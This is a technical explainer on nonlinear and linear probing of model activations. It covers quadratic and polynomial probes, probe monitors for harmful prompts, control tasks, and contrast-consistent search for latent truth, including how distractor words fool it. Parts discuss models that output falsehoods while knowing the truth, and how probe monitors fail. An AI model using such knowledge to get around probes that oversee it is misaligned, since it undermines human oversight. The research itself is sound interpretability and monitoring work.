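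The table A also describes the shape of the boundary. Every symmetric table has perpendicular axes q₁, q₂, … (its eigenvectors) and matching numbers λ₁, λ₂, … (its eigenvalues) such that

hᵀAh = λ₁(q₁·h)² + λ₂(q₂·h)² + …

The quadratic part of the score is therefore a weighted sum of squared projections. If all the eigenvalues have the same sign, the boundary is closed, like an ellipsoid. If one is much larger than the rest, the boundary is close to a pair of parallel planes, and the score depends mainly on the size of a single projection. For an XOR of two neurons, the term x₁x₂ has eigenvalues of opposite sign, ½ and −½, along the two diagonals of the square.

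For "country", the largest eigenvalue in magnitude was −8.47, more than three times the size of the next. The minus sign means that a text scores lower the further its projection is from zero, in either direction. A large eigenvalue can be misleading if the activations hardly vary along its axis, so the solver tested the axis on its own. The squared projection onto it gave an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.97 for all eight axes.

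To identify the axis, the solver compared it with the directions of the linear probes. Its cosine similarity was 0.87 with the probe for "food" and below 0.4 with those for the other features. The solver then ranked texts by (w·h)², where w is the food probe's direction. This score predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.976, slightly better than the quadratic probe, even though the solver had fitted w only to food labels.

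The network therefore stores two features on one axis. Let f be +1 if the text mentions a food and −1 if not, and let c be the same for a country. The projection on the food axis is roughly

s = f(α − βc), with α greater than β and both positive.

The sign of s gives "food", and its size is α − β for texts that mention a country and α + β for the rest. So s = αf − βfc, which means the axis carries "food" plus the product of "food" and "country". Another solver equivalently described the code as an XOR with "food". The four combinations of the two features were almost equally common among 1,500 texts, so the network isn't exploiting a correlation between the labels.

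### Families of nonlinear probe

In a large model one rarely knows the shape of a code in advance, so researchers choose a family of probes and fit it. The number of weights varies enormously. This table compares the puzzle's 64 activations with the 5,120 of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2:

| Probe | Score | Weights for 64 activations | Weights for 5,120 activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | w·h + b | 65 | 5,121 |
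| Full quadratic | hᵀAh + w·h + b | 2,145 | 13.1 million |
| Polynomial of degree 5, 64 projections per degree | w·h + b + weighted powers of projections | 16,705 | 1.3 million |
| MLP, 64 hidden neurons | v·g(Wh + a) + b | 4,225 | 327,809 |
| Gaussian kernel | sum of αᵢ exp(−γ‖h − hᵢ‖²) | one per training example | one per training example |

A full polynomial quickly becomes impractical. At degree five it would have about 29 quadrillion weights for 5,120 activations. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, avoid this by building each degree out of a limited number of projections. Their truncated polynomial classifier computes

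score = b + w·h + the sum of λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·h)ᵏ,

with k running from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. Each term raises one projection to a power and gives it a positive or negative weight. The rule for "country" is the special case with a single squared projection and a negative weight.

Oldfield and colleagues fit the linear probe first and freeze it, then fit the squared terms, then the cubed ones, and so on. A monitor can therefore stop after any degree. It can also compute further terms only for prompts whose classification is still uncertain. This often gave about the same accuracy as the full polynomial, while using little more compute on average than a linear probe.

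They tested the method on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many disguised harmful requests. They trained on 80% of its 86,800 training prompts and tested on a separate set of about 1,700. The F1 scores below combine the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The bilinear probe is a quadratic probe with few projections, and the MLP has about as many weights as the polynomial.

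| Model | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 84.8 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear probe on every model, but never by more than 1.4 points overall. For particular categories of harmful prompt, its accuracy advantage reached 10% on some models. All the probes' scores fell by far more than 1.4 points between the held-out part of the training data and the separate test set. On Gemma, for example, the linear probe fell from 97.8 to 88.0. Most of the remaining errors probably come from differences between the two sets of prompts, which a curved boundary does little to fix.

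The polynomial was also harder to interpret than the one for "country". Oldfield and colleagues can calculate how much each pair of neurons adds to a score. When a prompt requested instructions to make a nuclear bomb, the total was 18.11, and the strongest pairs added about 0.005 each. They concede that such dense combinations mean little to people.

A kernel probe compares a new activation vector with every training example and takes a weighted sum of the similarities. With the similarity (1 + h·hᵢ)², this gives a full quadratic probe without listing every pair of neurons, so a probe trained on 2,400 examples has 2,400 coefficients instead of 13.1 million. The Gaussian kernel in the table depends only on distance and can fit boundaries of almost any shape. But fitting takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples, so *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP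 Audio Embeddings* (2026), a study of how a model encodes properties of sound, caps the training set at 10,000 examples. It uses the kernel probe as an approximate upper limit on what any nonlinear probe could recover, alongside a linear probe with 513 weights and an MLP with about 32,900.

MLP probes are the most common choice because they are easy to train and assume little about the shape of the code. They can be small, since two hidden neurons are enough for a magnitude code. But a fitted MLP, unlike a quadratic probe, has no eigenvalues to inspect. The puzzle's solver used an MLP probe to find that the network encoded "country", then a quadratic probe to find where.

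*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) argues that a good family of nonlinear probes should not depend on the choice of coordinates, since two networks can do the same computation with different internal coordinates. Quadratic probes meet this requirement for linear changes of coordinates, because rotating or stretching the activations turns one quadratic function into another. A Gaussian kernel with a fixed γ does not, because stretching one axis changes which examples count as close.

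Researchers don't always know whether their probe is linear. Some had used MASC, a probe defined geometrically, without checking. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) proves that its decision boundary is quadratic. If such a probe succeeds where logistic regression fails, the extra squared terms may be the reason.

### Cheaper things to try first

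A linear probe can sometimes find the feature if one changes the labels or restricts the data, as in the Othello example. Restricting the data should also work for "country". In texts that mention a food, f is always +1, so the projection is α − βc, which is linear in c. A linear probe trained only on those texts should detect "country", and so should one trained only on texts without food, with its direction reversed. To search for such a code, one can split the data by each known feature in turn and refit the linear probe on each half. With seven other features, this takes only 14 probes.

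A feature that is encoded nonlinearly in one layer may be linear in another. In the puzzle, each of the network's eight outputs is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer passed through a sigmoid, so each output is itself a linear probe of that layer. Since the output for "country" is right more than 95% of the time, "country" must be linearly decodable there. This also proves that the second layer contains the information, since the later layers have no other input. In a transformer this inference can fail, because attention may have brought the information from another token between the two layers, so one should probe the other tokens too.

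A third option is to remove everything a linear probe could use and then train a nonlinear probe on what is left. For a yes-or-no feature, one can project the activations onto the plane perpendicular to the difference between the two class averages. Both classes then have the same average, so logistic regression fails as it does on XOR. This would change little for "country", whose class averages already coincide. Erasing the direction for "food" would be more informative, because a nonlinear probe for "country" should lose most of its accuracy if the two features share that direction.

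A nonlinear probe can succeed after such an erasure even if the network has no separate nonlinear code for the feature. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) shows this with models that predict the properties of molecules and materials. It removed the part of the activations that was linearly predictable from a substance's chemical composition, then tried to predict the average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. A linear probe explained none of the variance in that mass, while boosted decision trees, a flexible nonlinear method, explained 68 to 95% of it.

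For example, suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a layer has three neurons with activations x, x² and x³. Removing everything linearly predictable from x sets the first neuron to zero, leaves the second unchanged because x² is uncorrelated with x, and turns the third into x³ − 0.6x. A linear probe can then no longer recover any of x, but a nonlinear probe can recover all of it, because x² gives the size of x and x³ − 0.6x then gives the sign. Yet the layer originally encoded x linearly. The paper recommends relying on linear probes after an erasure, but the nonlinear probe is more relevant for someone who wants to delete information from a model, because it shows that the information is still there.

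### Did the network compute the feature, or did the probe?

A quadratic probe can learn "food XOR person" from the puzzle network's activations, even though the network doesn't need this combination and may never have computed it. Both features are linear, so the probe can multiply the two projections to get the right answer. Its success would show only that the activations contain "food" and "person". More flexible probes can compute more complicated functions, or memorise which words go with which label.

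*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they also trained probes to predict random tags. Each word in the vocabulary kept the same tag wherever it occurred, so "cat" might always be tagged as a verb. Because the tags are random, ELMo would not have learned them, and a probe has to memorise the tag for each word. They call this a control task, and define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

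| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so its advantage on the real tags could easily come from memorising words. An MLP with ten hidden neurons was nearly as accurate and memorised much less. Dropout, the usual way to stop MLP probes from overfitting, did not help.

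The results were harder to interpret when the probes had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. An MLP got 92.3% right and a bilinear probe 89.0%. But the MLP scored 93.0% on the control task, higher than on the real one. Its three-point lead over the bilinear probe could therefore come from grammatical information that only a nonlinear probe can read, or from the MLP learning the task itself.

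*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that control tasks are also flawed, because the activations may contain information about the random labels. Each label depends on the word, and the activations usually encode which word it is, so success on the control task reflects both the activations and the probe.

The opposite error is to credit the network with a feature that the probe computes itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but a control task measures memorisation and can miss a simple calculation by the probe. For example, a quadratic probe for "food XOR person" might be unable to memorise random labels and still compute the XOR from its two parts. To detect this, one could train the same probe on other XORs that the network has no use for. If the probe reads them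 equally well, its success on the XOR of interest is little evidence that the network encodes it.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that simpler probes are better. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a feature T and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the feature T, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations R are known. No probe's average log loss can be below H(T | R), so H(T) minus the loss is a lower bound on the information that the activations carry about the feature. The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound, however complex it is. On this view, there is no difference between saying that a probe learns the task and saying that the activations encode the feature.

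Pimentel and colleagues then point out that if every sentence produces different activations, one could in principle work out the sentence from its activations. The activations would therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so we could learn about the language from a perfect probe but nothing about the network.

Real probes can underestimate how much information activations contain. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model whose activations reflect context, with word vectors that ignore it. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as the word vectors do. But in six of 11 languages, the estimate for BERT was lower because the probes had limited training data. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should define how *easy* information is to extract, and suggested a 2020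 theory of "usable information" by Xu and colleagues as a possible starting point.

Usable information is the information about a feature that probes from a chosen family can extract. It equals the average log loss of the best constant guess minus that of the best probe in the family. For a balanced XOR of two neurons, it is 0 bits for linear probes and 1 bit for quadratic ones. Unlike mutual information, it can increase from one layer to the next, which is consistent with linear probes for an image's category improving in later layers. Because it depends on the family, one reports how much information a linear or quadratic probe can use rather than whether the information is present.

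Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels using a probe, which also reflects how hard the probe is to learn. A sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, use its predictions to compress the next batch, and retrain on everything sent so far, repeating this until all the labels are sent. A label that the probe predicted with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits for p = 0.9 and 1 bit for p = 0.5. The total is small if the feature is easy to read, because the probe predicts well after a few examples, and large if the probe has to memorise the labels.

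Description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels, separates real tags from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. On ELMo's first layer, an MLP probe had an accuracy of 97.5% on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9% on random tags, but the real tags took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones 515. Another version of the method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave 85 and 470 kilobits. On ELMo's input vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the description length was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302.

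By this standard, the evidence for "country" is very strong. The direction came from the food probe, so the country labels only had to supply a minus sign and a threshold. A rule that short can't contain a memorised list of countries or combine scattered clues, so the network must already have arranged the texts by whether they mention a country. The MLP's higher AUROC of 0.987 would not have been enough to show this.

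These worries mostly concern what one can infer about the network from a probe's success. Someone who only wants to detect harmful requests can let the probe do some of the computation, as long as it still works on new inputs. The choice of probe also matters less when comparing models or layers. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that nonlinear probes were more accurate than linear ones but gave the same ranking of models and the same rise and fall across layers. It kept linear probes for its main experiments.

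### Nonlinear probes and controls in recent studies

Nadaf (2026) shows in *Steerable but Not Decodable* how a control can prevent a false discovery. Nadaf studied function vectors, which are average differences between a model's activations on prompts with and without worked examples of a task. Adding one to the activations can make the model do the task, such as naming a country's capital. Nadaf tested whether the right answer could also be read from the activations before steering, for 12 tasks in each of six models (72 cases).

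The simplest decoder was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to the activations of an earlier layer. Nadaf counted it as successful if the right token was among its top ten predictions more than 10% of the time, and it succeeded in 61 cases. A "tuned" version, which rescales each activation before applying the output layer, succeeded in one more. An MLP probe with 1,024 hidden neurons succeeded in another five, and no decoder succeeded in the remaining five.

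The MLP needed a control because it was very large relative to the number of inputs. It had an output for each token in the model's vocabulary, which meant over 130 million weights for Llama 3.1, while no task had more than 95 different inputs. Nadaf trained a second copy with the answers shuffled among the inputs, and counted a case only if the real probe beat this copy by at least five percentage points on unseen inputs. For the first letter of a word in Gemma 2, the correct answer was in the real probe's top ten 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens.

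When the task was to name the usual colour of an object, the real probe succeeded 82 to 88% of the time in all six models, but the control succeeded 88 to 99% of the time. There are few common colour words, so a probe that always lists the same ten will usually include the right one. Without the control, Nadaf would have reported that all six models encoded the colour in a form the MLP could read.

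Only the MLP recovered the five cases that Nadaf describes as nonlinearly encoded, but the study did not train an ordinary linear probe. The logit lens reads only the directions that the model's output layer uses, and rescaling the activations changes those directions only slightly. A linear probe with freely fitted weights might have recovered some or all of the five.

A good control reproduces the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from earlier positions worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each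 position. All 50 main probes outperformed the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have detected something besides position.

Nonlinear probes can also help show that information is missing. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and condenses each caption into one vector. They trained probes to read spatial relations such as "on" from that vector, then tested them on captions with the relation replaced, for example by "beneath". The score is the probe's accuracy on the new relation minus chance, with a maximum of about 0.94. In the last layer, a linear probe scored 0.066 and a nonlinear probe (an MLP) only 0.086, while a linear probe given only the caption's word counts scored 0.359.

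In the second layer, the MLP raised the score from 0.045 to 0.214, so the relation was partly present there in a nonlinear form. By the tenth layer this advantage had disappeared. A linear probe scored 0.93 on the last layer's activations for the relation word, instead of those for the whole caption. Garg and Shani conclude that CLIP loses the relation when it condenses the caption, rather than encoding it nonlinearly.

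That is the most likely explanation, though they accept that they can't exclude a nonlinear code. The MLP had only about 1,200 training captions for 16 relations. On word counts, where the information was certainly present, it scored 0.218, well below the linear probe's 0.359, so the shortage of data clearly hurt its performance. MLP probes also missed the onion code in small recurrent networks. A probe designed for a particular code can succeed where a general-purpose probe fails, but the researcher has to guess the code first.

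### Decoders that answer in words

All these probes look for a feature that someone has already chosen. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction by using language models as the decoder. One copy of the model under study receives a single activation vector and writes a description of it. Another copy receives only the description and reconstructs the vector. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, with no labels for any feature. After training, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

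Such a decoder can reveal features that nobody thought to probe for. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The decoder's descriptions suggested that the model had assumed the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

The decoder is also the most flexible probe one could use, since it is a whole language model. It can fill in details that sound likely but have no other support. Given a text about a historical dynasty, it might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred across neighbouring tokens.

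Training on reconstruction discourages false descriptions only to the extent that they make the reconstructed vector worse. If a feature explains very little of the variance, like the weak XOR signal described earlier, a description could omit or misstate it with almost no effect on the reconstruction, even if a linear probe could read the feature.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to test whether it reflected something the model used. While Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the word. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" along with related words, converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed accordingly about half the time.

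## What does contrast-consistent search find when truth is not a direction?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) fits a probe without labels by looking for a direction along which opposite answers to the same question get opposite scores, in the hope that this direction represents truth. If truth is not a direction in the activations, CCS can find another property of the questions, such as an irrelevant word in the prompt, or it can fit noise. Its loss can be just as low in these cases as when it finds truth.

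Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to avoid labels because people may be unable to judge the answers of a very capable model. Such a model might also output falsehoods because its training rewarded them, even though its activations distinguish true statements from false ones. Burns and colleagues argued that truth follows logical rules that few other features follow, so searching for a feature that follows those rules might find truth.

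### From contrast pairs to predictions

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair by completing it with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For film reviews, the two completions might be "positive" and "negative". Burns and colleagues ran both halves of each pair through the model and stored the last-token activations, h⁺ for "Yes" and h⁻ for "No".

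The two halves differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the first difference, CCS subtracts the average h⁺ from each h⁺ and the average h⁻ from each h⁻. Without this normalisation, a probe could get a perfect loss just by checking whether the text ends in "Yes".

A linear probe then gives each half a probability of being true, p⁺ or p⁻, by computing σ(w·h + b) from the normalised activations. Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

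consistency loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)².

The consistency loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, so a probe that always outputs 0.5 satisfies it. The confidence loss penalises that probe, but not one that always outputs 0. The two losses add up to zero only if the probe gives one member of every pair a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0. Burns and colleagues trained each probe from ten random starting points and kept the one with the lowest loss.

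To answer a question, CCS averages the two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes":

p̃ = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)].

It predicts "Yes" if p̃ is above 0.5, which happens exactly when the "Yes" half scores higher than the "No" half.

The loss doesn't determine which output means "true", because a probe that gives 1 to every false half and 0 to every true half also has zero loss. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the right answers and kept the better one. They also suggested a way to choose without labels. If CCS puts two statements in different groups, one of them must be false, so the statement that both are true is also false, and the group CCS puts it in is the false group.

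Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly was 67.2% accurate, after an adjustment that made both answers equally common. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS beat direct questions by 13 points for T5 and by less than two for UnifiedQA, but did worse for RoBERTa.

Burns and colleagues also put a series of absurdly wrong answers in front of each question. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They noticed that correct answers in front of the question had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may simply have confused the model, even though the result looks like a model outputting falsehoods while its activations still contain the truth.

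### Truth as an XOR

Whether a completed question is true depends on two things, the right answer to the question and the word at the end. Let y be +1 if the right answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No", and let s be +1 if the text ends in "Yes" and −1 if it ends in "No". The text is true when the two agree, so its truth is the product ys, which is an XOR up to sign:

| Text | y | s | Truth, ys |
|---|---|---|---|
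| Are cats mammals? Yes | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Are cats mammals? No | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Are cats reptiles? Yes | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Are cats reptiles? No | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose that the activations contain y and s as separate directions u and v, but not their product. Then

h = c + yu + sv,

where c is everything else about the question and is the same in both halves. Normalisation removes sv, because s is always +1 in one group and always −1 in the other. The two halves of each pair are then identical, so any probe gives them the same probability p. The loss is (2p − 1)² + p², which is smallest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. The averaged prediction p̃ is 0.5 for every question, so CCS has found nothing. Yet an ordinary linear probe with labels could read the right answer y perfectly along u.

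Now suppose that the network also stores the product along a third direction z, perpendicular to the rest:

h = c + yu + sv + ysz.

If "Yes" and "No" are correct equally often, normalisation does not change the product, and the halves of each pair differ by 2yz. A probe with weights along z gives the two halves opposite scores, so p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1. The confidence loss approaches zero as the weights grow, and is below 0.0001 when the scores are +5 and −5.

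Linear CCS therefore finds truth only where the network has already combined the answer with the appended word. Burns and colleagues acknowledge a similar condition, that the model must actively evaluate whether the input is true. Doing so could help a language model predict what comes next, since text probably continues differently after a false claim than after a true one.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) reports directions corresponding to ys, y and s in a related case. Schouten and Bloem gave the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 statements that placed a city in the right or the wrong country, with and without "not". The first direction in the activations separated true statements from false ones. The second, perpendicular to the first, showed whether the city was in the named country, and the third showed whether the statement contained "not".

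But the product may be present only in some layers. When Fabien Roger repeated the CCS experiments in early 2023, he added irrelevant text after the answer. In GPT-J, this hurt CCS at the last layer, which mainly serves to predict the next token, but CCS worked much better in the middle layers.

The comparison with logistic regression can also mislead. Burns and colleagues gave the logistic regression both halves side by side and trained it to predict the right answer, y, which it can do from u alone, without the product. The gap between 71.2% and 83.7% may therefore partly reflect questions for which the model encoded the answer but not the truth of the completed text.

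CCS also needs balanced data. If the right answer is "Yes" for 99% of the questions, ys is nearly the same as s, and normalisation removes most of it. The average of y is then 0.98, so normalisation reduces the product to s(y − 0.98)z. For a question whose answer is "Yes", the two halves are only 2% as far apart as they would be in balanced data. If every answer is "Yes", normalisation removes the product entirely.

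### Any labelling of the questions satisfies the loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that the CCS loss cannot identify truth by itself. The proof starts from an arbitrary yes-or-no labelling of the questions, such as whether each contains the letter "z". Suppose a probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version of every question with a "z", and the reverse for every other question. The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The averaged prediction is "Yes" exactly when the question contains a "z".

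This is their first theorem, and the proof just substitutes these probabilities into the loss. With 600 questions there are 2⁶⁰⁰ labellings, and each corresponds to a probe with a perfect loss. Two of these labellings are the right answers and their opposites. In the earlier example, CCS rewards the product of s with any property of the question, including y.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so the second theorem covers imperfect ones. Given any probe and any labelling, we can replace the probe's output p with 1 − p for both halves of every pair where its prediction disagrees with the labelling. The new probe predicts the labelling and has the same loss as the old one.

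The second theorem requires a small correction to the confidence loss. Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.3 for a pair, which gives a loss of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. After the replacement the outputs are 0.1 and 0.7, and the loss is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The loss changes because the original confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues instead use the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which makes the total loss 0.05 in both cases.

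Both theorems establish only that such a probe exists as a mathematical function. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the type of probe in use may be unable to express it, and that training may not find it. A linear probe can't produce every possible labelling of all possible questions, but on a small training set it can usually fit almost any labelling, including a random one. With 600 questions and GPT-J's 4,096 activations, the only exceptions would normally be "Yes" to everything and "No" to everything. Normalisation excludes those two because it makes the average score of the "Yes" halves equal to that of the "No" halves, so the scores can't all be positive in one group and all negative in the other.

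A low training loss is therefore no evidence that CCS has found truth. Roger found that the loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.20, the value for a probe that always outputs 0.4. On new pairs, the probes often rated both halves as true or both as false. Their predictions were still often right, because a prediction depends only on which half scores higher.

### What would a nonlinear CCS probe find?

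If the activations contain y and s but not their product, one could use a nonlinear probe to compute the product. Burns and colleagues say that "nonlinear projections can also work", but give no results for them. The main follow-up studies also used linear probes, so the case for nonlinear CCS must come from the mathematics, which is not encouraging.

In the example without the product, normalisation makes the two halves identical, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can score them differently. A nonlinear probe would need activations that still contain s. If we skip normalisation, a quadratic probe can multiply the projections on u and v to get ys, and its loss can fall to zero. But a probe that uses only s also has zero loss, and it answers "Yes" to every question. Training would probably find this second probe first, since the last word of the text is usually very salient.

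Adding a penalty for giving the same answer too often would exclude this solution but not the others. A quadratic probe can multiply s by any linearly decodable property of the question, such as its topic, its length or whether it mentions a country, or by any weighted sum of these properties. Each product gives opposite scores to the two halves of a pair, so each can satisfy the loss. A linear probe can find one of these products instead of truth only if the network has stored it, whereas a quadratic probe can compute any of them.

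Normalising the activations would not reliably prevent this in a real model either, because it only makes the averages of the two groups equal. If the "Yes" halves vary more than the "No" halves along some direction, a nonlinear probe can still recover some information about s.

A more flexible probe can find nonlinearly encoded truth, but it can also find far more false solutions, and CCS has no labels to tell them apart. A supervised nonlinear probe has less of this problem because, although it may overfit, labels for a varied set of questions rule out solutions that track topic or length. When truth is encoded nonlinearly, even a small labelled dataset is probably more useful than a more flexible version of CCS. Trying another layer or token, where the network may have computed the product, is easier still.

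### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues showed that linear CCS finds irrelevant properties in practice too. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, prompts that each contained a film review and ended by calling it "positive" or "negative". They then added "Banana" after half of the prompts and "Shed" after the rest, using the same word for both prompts in a pair. The unsupervised methods had classified the reviews well without the extra words, but accuracy fell to 50% when they were added. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

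The probe must have detected the product of the extra word and the label before it. Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give them the same score and have a high loss. The product has opposite signs in the two halves, and the probe's averaged prediction is "Banana" or "Shed". So Chinchilla had apparently stored this product as a direction, even though the product was useless to the model. Doubts about this explanation prompted Marks's XOR experiments on LLaMA-2.

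In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, either positive or negative. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. As Farquhar and colleagues note, the probe may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the appended label. This is the simplest explanation, and it again makes the detected feature an XOR of the two words.

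Logistic regression trained with labels still classified the reviews well in these experiments. Truth was therefore still decodable, but it was no longer the most salient difference between the halves. The effect varied between models and datasets. With T5-FLAN-XXL, which was trained to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before the probes reliably picked it up. When Chinchilla classified texts by topic, the right answer was more salient than "Banana" or "Shed", and CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word.

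With T5-11B on the topic task, every unsupervised method was close to chance, while logistic regression solved the task. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the information was linearly encoded but not salient enough. The result also fits the case where the product is missing, meaning that the activations encoded the right answer y but not the truth of the completed text. Their logistic regression, like that of Burns and colleagues, took both halves of each contrast pair as input, so it needed only y. Training logistic regression on single halves, with the truth of each half as the label, would show which explanation is right.

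Farquhar and colleagues expect that later methods with more logical constraints would avoid distractions as crude as "Banana", but not all distractions. A character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own, so consistency alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

### How much of the work does the loss do?

Much of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs rather than the loss. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which takes the difference between the normalised halves of each pair and uses the first principal component of these differences as the probe. This method does not optimise for consistency or confidence, but its average accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Scott Emmons noted in 2023 that it was about 97 to 98% as effective as CCS, and concluded that the results come mainly from the pairs. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also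 agreed on individual questions more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

Roger also tested untrained probes with random weights. Their accuracy was often far above 50%, although trained probes did better. This is partly because one can reverse a probe that is usually wrong, and partly because the two halves of a pair are nearly identical except for their truth. If truth accounts for half of the variance in the differences between halves, and the other half is spread evenly over many directions, a random direction picks up a varying mix of truth and noise, and its average accuracy is 75%. CCS should therefore be compared with an untrained probe rather than with 50% accuracy.

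Roger also tested whether CCS finds a unique direction by training a series of probes, each with weights perpendicular to those of all earlier probes. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 probes. In UnifiedQA, it was 92% for the first and 91% for the second. But removing the difference between the average true and average false activations reduced both CCS and supervised probes to chance accuracy.

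These two results are compatible. If the true examples all lie at (1, 1, …, 1) and the false ones at (−1, −1, …, −1), each neuron alone is a perfect probe, and these probes are all perpendicular. But the classes differ along only one direction, the diagonal. A CCS probe whose cosine similarity with that direction is 0.3 can be accurate, and removing the probe's direction leaves 95% of the distance between the classes. Finding 20 good probes therefore shows that CCS doesn't isolate the direction that contains all the linear information, but it doesn't imply that the model has 20 separate representations of truth.

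Schouten and Bloem tested the two losses separately on five datasets where CCS works well. Accuracy was between 81 and 100% with only the confidence loss, and between 60 and 70% with only the consistency loss, although consistency was the original idea behind the method. The consistency loss does worse because a probe can satisfy it with a direction along which the activations hardly vary. Both scores are then close to zero, so the two probabilities are near 0.5 and add up to about 1. The confidence loss steers the probe towards directions with a lot of variation, and contrast pairs are designed so that truth is often one of them. If something else varies more, the confidence loss steers the probe away from truth.

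They therefore propose measuring consistency relative to the variation along each direction. One version takes the variance of the sum of the two halves' scores and subtracts the variance of each score. The result is twice the covariance of the two scores, so the best direction is the one with the most negative covariance. In the example with y, s and their product, a property that both halves share has a positive covariance, while ys has a negative one, as does the product of s with "Banana".

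Standard linear algebra gives all these directions at once, ranked by strength and without random starting points. On datasets where CCS was reliable, the top direction was almost exactly as accurate as CCS. The principal component of the differences also did well on most of these datasets. But at the full stop after statements about cities, it was right only 51% of the time, compared with 98% for CCS. The choice of method therefore sometimes matters more than Emmons's comparison suggests.

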